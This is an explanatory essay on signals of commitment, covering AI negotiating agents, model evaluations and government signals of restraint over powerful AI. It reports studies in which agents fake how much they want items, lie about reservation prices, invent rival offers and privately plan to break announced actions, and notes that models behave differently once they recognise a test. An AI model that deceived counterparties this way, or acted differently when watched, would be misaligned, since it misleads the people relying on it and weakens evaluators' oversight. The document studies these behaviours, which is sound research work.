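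Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's card reports that Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated much more often than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behavior so far. A tester could randomly choose whether to tell a model that its choices will affect its future treatment, tell it that they won't, or tell it nothing. If the model gives up more when told that its choices will affect its treatment, it may be giving up some of that to influence its treatment and not to get the thing on offer.

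### Strength is not feeling

None of these tests shows whether a model feels anything. Trade-offs are only part of the evidence that animals have feelings, which also includes similarities between their nervous systems and ours. Keeling and colleagues therefore consider the inference from trade-offs to feelings weaker for language models.

When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the descriptions so that a person called Maya visited the zones, steering affected the model's own choice about as much as before. The steering seems to have made the place itself look good or bad to anyone, including someone who had never been there. Its effect on the model's choice therefore doesn't show that the model remembered a good or bad experience of its own.

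## Judging signals of commitment sent by AI agents, developers and governments

AI agents now bargain and coordinate on behalf of people and companies, so they make claims about how much their side wants something and what they will do next. A false claim can bring a better deal, and the agent usually loses nothing by making it. Anyone who relies on these claims needs to know how often agents mislead and what an agent or its owner would lose by doing so.

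### Conceding what the agent never wanted

AI agents were already faking preference strength in 2017. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had private values for the items, totaling 10, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practiced maximizing their own scores.

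In one conversation with a person, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It asked for the hats and all four books. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The agent scored 10 and the person 6. Giving up the books looked like a concession, but the agent lost no points by it. The researchers found many cases like this, although nobody had designed the agents to do it.

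The agents that bargained hardest did worse with people than with other software. They reached a deal with a person 57% of the time, compared with 77% for agents that merely imitated people, because many people preferred getting nothing to giving in. Counting the failed negotiations, the hard bargainers averaged 4.6 points and the imitators 4.7.

Current models still mislead, but they often gain little from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over groceries. Each agent had a reservation price, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept, which directly measures preference strength. In some trials, one agent knew both prices, while the other knew only its own and the likely range of its partner's.

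Another model rated how honest the better-informed agent was about its own price, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for keeping quiet without misleading. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price.

Even so, the better-informed side usually got the worse deal. When Claude Opus 4.7 played both roles and only the seller knew both prices, the seller got 28% of the available gain and the buyer 69%. The less-informed agents made more ambitious demands, and their partners moved toward those demands. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents could work out what a partner valued, but the final deal depended heavily on the opening offers. So an agent's firm opening demand, or even the final price it gets, isn't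 good evidence of how much its side wants the deal.

That may change as developers train agents to bargain. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to make a profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. Allowing agents to lie doesn't seem to have the same benefit. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents that were allowed to deceive made up more claims but didn't win single-round bids more often.

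Models also differ a lot in how often they lie. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, ran 13 models through negotiations from business-school courses, and an AI judge found lie rates from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for instance, was 50% in those negotiations and 23% in negotiations over several issues. The researchers suggest this is because arguments about price rely on claims that are hard to check, such as claims about costs, urgency and other offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented other offers.

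### Plans, announcements and actions

An agent can also mislead others about what it will do next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested this with GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Announcements were free and not binding.

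In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3. Ordering the expensive dish instead raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 but lowers each of the others' by 1.2, so if all five order it, each gets only 2. A selfish diner would therefore like the others to order the cheap dish and might promise to do the same.

When all the players in a group were the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in this game but only 15% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort any player makes. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in that second game, but broke 62% in a game where one player has to volunteer for the good of the rest. Llama's rates ranged from 10% to 99%. A model's honesty in one game was therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another.

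When agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned privately to do so. In the most deceptive conditions, over 90% of broken announcements came from agents that had planned to announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its broken announcements were planned. In most of the other cases, it changed its plan after hearing from the other agents.

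These plans are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. Shi and colleagues told the agents to maximize their outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. They also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action, and that the rates they report don't estimate how often agents deceive people in ordinary use.

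Broken announcements also weren't always harmful. Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which earned each of them almost 3. And agents could announce their orders honestly without cooperating. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, they at first promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their earnings stayed at 2.

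Agents that took announcements seriously did badly among agents that didn't. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. Llama seems to have treated the others' promises as commitments.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) seems more encouraging about free messages. Four small models played repeated two-player games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. Agents switched actions between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. Both players also chose the cooperative action more often when there were messages.

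But this measures whether an agent repeats its last action, not whether it keeps its word. An agent that promised to cooperate and then defected in every round would count as perfectly stable. Much of the improvement also came from two models that, without messages, had switched actions in more than 90% of rounds. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested four other models and found that messages changed the results of most games, but with no predictable pattern. Anyone who plans to rely on agents' announcements should therefore test the models they will use together, in a situation close to the real one.

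### What an agent could lose

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or very costly. Many of the costs that bind people don't bind software. For example, a person who waits a week for a better price gives up time and peace of mind, while an AI agent gives up nothing by waiting, although its owner may need the goods sooner.

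A deposit is more promising. Suppose each diner puts down 5 and loses it if it orders a different dish from the one it announced. A diner that announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one would then gain 3.8 but lose 5. However, it could still announce the expensive dish and order it, as the Claude and GPT-5.2 agents learned to do. The deposit makes announcements reliable, but to make the diners cooperate, the organizer would have to keep the deposit of anyone who ordered the expensive dish, even if they had announced it.

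The deposit is also the owner's money. It restrains the agent only if the agent acts to avoid losing it, perhaps because the developer trained the agent to protect its owner's money. We can't assume this, just as we can't assume that a model cares about the coins in a preference test. If the owner chose the deposit, its size is some evidence of how much the owner wants the deal. But it is little evidence of what either of them wants if the agent chose it from a large budget that nobody checks.

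Computation costs money too, but it separates honest agents from dishonest ones only if lying takes more of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, model an agent that has to explain its proposals to another agent, which sometimes checks the explanation. Suppose a false explanation gains $V$ if it succeeds and loses $L$ if the other agent catches it, which happens with probability $p$. The payoffs in their model imply that lying doesn't pay if

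$$p(V+L) \ge V - (C_{\text{false}} - C_{\text{true}})$$

where the last two terms are the costs of producing a false explanation and a true one. (The paper prints their difference with the opposite sign, but it follows from the payoffs in this form.) If $V$ is 10 and $L$ is 30, and both explanations take the same amount of computation, the checks have to catch at least 25% of lies. This is true whether the explanations take a second or a day to produce. If a false explanation costs 4 more, catching 15% is enough.

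Bańka and Chudziak tested their approach with a simulated trader and risk manager. When the trader made specific claims that the risk manager could check, more borderline but acceptable proposals got through, and few bad ones did. Part of this result was built into the experiment, because the risk manager had to refuse borderline proposals that came without such claims. Few bad proposals got through at any level of checking, so it is hard to tell how much the checks deterred lying.

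Reputation can give an agent a reason to keep its promises if it expects to deal with the same partners again. But Hammond and colleagues point out that owners can easily create and destroy agents. Suppose an agent would gain 5 by breaking a promise and lose a reputation worth 20 in future deals. That loss should deter it. If the owner can replace it with a new agent and win back everyone's trust for 1, though, breaking the promise leaves the owner 4 better off.

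Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that others can track their behavior. These would work best if they could be traced to the owner, who can't take on a new identity as easily as an agent can. A receiver should ask what the owner would lose if the agent broke its commitment, and whether the owner controls the agent well enough for the risk of that loss to influence the agent's behavior.

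Software can also make some commitments that people can't. An agent could delete private information after using it, whereas a person can't forget on purpose. Other agents could in theory read an agent's code, or run a copy of it to see what it would do. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of transparency had not yet found practical uses. The receiver would also need proof that the software it inspected was the software making the decision.

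### Sunk costs and tied hands

Governments have long had to judge one another's commitments, particularly in crises that could lead to war. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A sender can sink costs, which means bearing them immediately whatever it does later, or tie its hands, which means arranging to bear a cost later if it goes back on its word. For example, a government ties its hands by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Mobilizing troops does some of both, because it costs money now and changes what the government would gain or lose by fighting.

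In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas to AI by imagining that rivals fear the United States will use powerful AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every domain indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack first, so the United States could benefit from showing that it would not use the advantage to destroy other countries.

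They consider four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the sender bears it | Example | Weakness as a signal of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Mobilizing troops | An aggressive state would bear it too |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would bear it too |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise | The penalty may be too small |
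| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some later | Assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth too little, or the state may take them back by force |

Sunk costs can show determination well. A government may find it worthwhile to mobilize troops for an island it claims only if it wants the island a lot, just as the workshop chore was worthwhile only for people who really wanted an evening slot.

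Signaling restraint reverses the incentives, because a government that fakes restraint gains more from being believed than a sincere one does. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to any government, and that an aggressive one would gain another 100 by later exploiting its advantage. A restrained government will accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one will accept up to 110, so it can match any signal the restrained one sends. Because the cost has already been incurred, it gives the aggressive government no reason to hold back once it has the advantage.

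Tied hands could solve this problem if the penalty for breaking the promise were large enough. With a penalty of 20, the aggressive government would still come out 80 ahead by exploiting its advantage. With a penalty of 120, it would do better to keep its promise, so even a rival that assumed the worst about its aims would find the promise credible.

It is hard to see where such a large penalty would come from. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the country seemed to benefit. Countries usually punish one another by withholding future cooperation, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need it. A sum of money that looks enormous today might also seem trivial after AI had made the country much richer.

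A government's aims can change as well. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once they have more power. Suppose a rival is certain that today's leaders are restrained, but sees a 30% chance that they or their successors would later exploit a decisive advantage. No signal about today's leaders can make the rival more than 70% confident that it will be safe. Credibility-enhancing displays have the same limitation.

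An AI developer that delays a profitable model for three months bears a sunk cost, which might show that it cares about safety. But a reckless developer might also delay if it expected a huge lead over its competitors and the delay helped it avoid regulation in the meantime. Observers would learn more from an arrangement that would cost the developer a lot if it later abandoned its safety commitments.

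Anyone judging a commitment should also ask what the company would have done anyway. Developers publish model specifications, which describe how they intend a model to behave, and Patell and Guest suggest adding a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. Research on making models follow these documents is expensive, but Patell and Guest point out that developers and governments already want models that behave as intended, so the spending is weak evidence of restraint. A public process for changing the document would add a little more evidence, because anyone removing the promise would have to do so openly.

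### The case for imperfect signals

Imbrie and colleagues made a more general case for costly signals in a 2023 report on AI for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that such signals can help governments and companies avoid misreading one another's intentions. A signal can help with this even if it isn't conclusive.

Patell and Guest agree that signals could be useful even though none of them would reassure a rival completely. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 30%, 50% and 40%, which makes the overall danger 6%. If the rival would attack only when the danger exceeded 5%, a signal that lowered the last figure to 20% would cut the danger to 3% and could prevent a war. The rival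 may also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case the commitment only has to last until then.

They therefore suggest combining several measures, such as regular diplomacy, more power for Congress over decisions to use force, and less secrecy toward Congress about weapons developed with AI. Some of these could backfire. For example, rivals might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were about to arrive.

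A government could go further by putting something valuable under someone else's control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country where it has little influence and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the question of when to return a deposit, because the chips could stay abroad indefinitely. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and a state powerful enough to threaten its rivals might also be able to take the chips back.

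The strongest commitment would make aggression impossible, for example through AI systems that always refused to help with it. Rivals would then have to confirm that the systems refused, that nobody had retrained them, and that no secret systems existed elsewhere. Patell and Guest consider all of this very difficult. They regard restraint as one option to compare with others, not necessarily the best.

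### Commitments that make threats credible

Better ways to keep promises also make it easier to carry out threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Suppose the victim values the files at $10,000 and thinks there is a 30% chance that the hacker will restore them after payment. The victim should pay at most $3,000. If the hacker could prove that payment would unlock the files automatically, the victim might pay up to $10,000.

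The Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, to deter attacks by guaranteeing a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. That guarantee would also have made a mistaken launch hard to stop. Suppose an automatic threat cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%, but has a 1.5% chance of responding to a false alarm. The total yearly risk would rise from 2% to about 2.5%.

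Letting a person override the system reduces this danger, but it also makes the threat less credible, which gives governments a reason to remove the override. Human control may not be enough anyway. In 2003, an automated American missile-defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to stop it but trusted it.

Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the situations in which AI systems can make binding commitments, and designing systems that can renegotiate when circumstances change. They also prefer to build trust through shared rules and reputation where possible. An agent could use a reputation to make its threats more credible, but it would have to earn that reputation by carrying out costly threats and escaping punishment.
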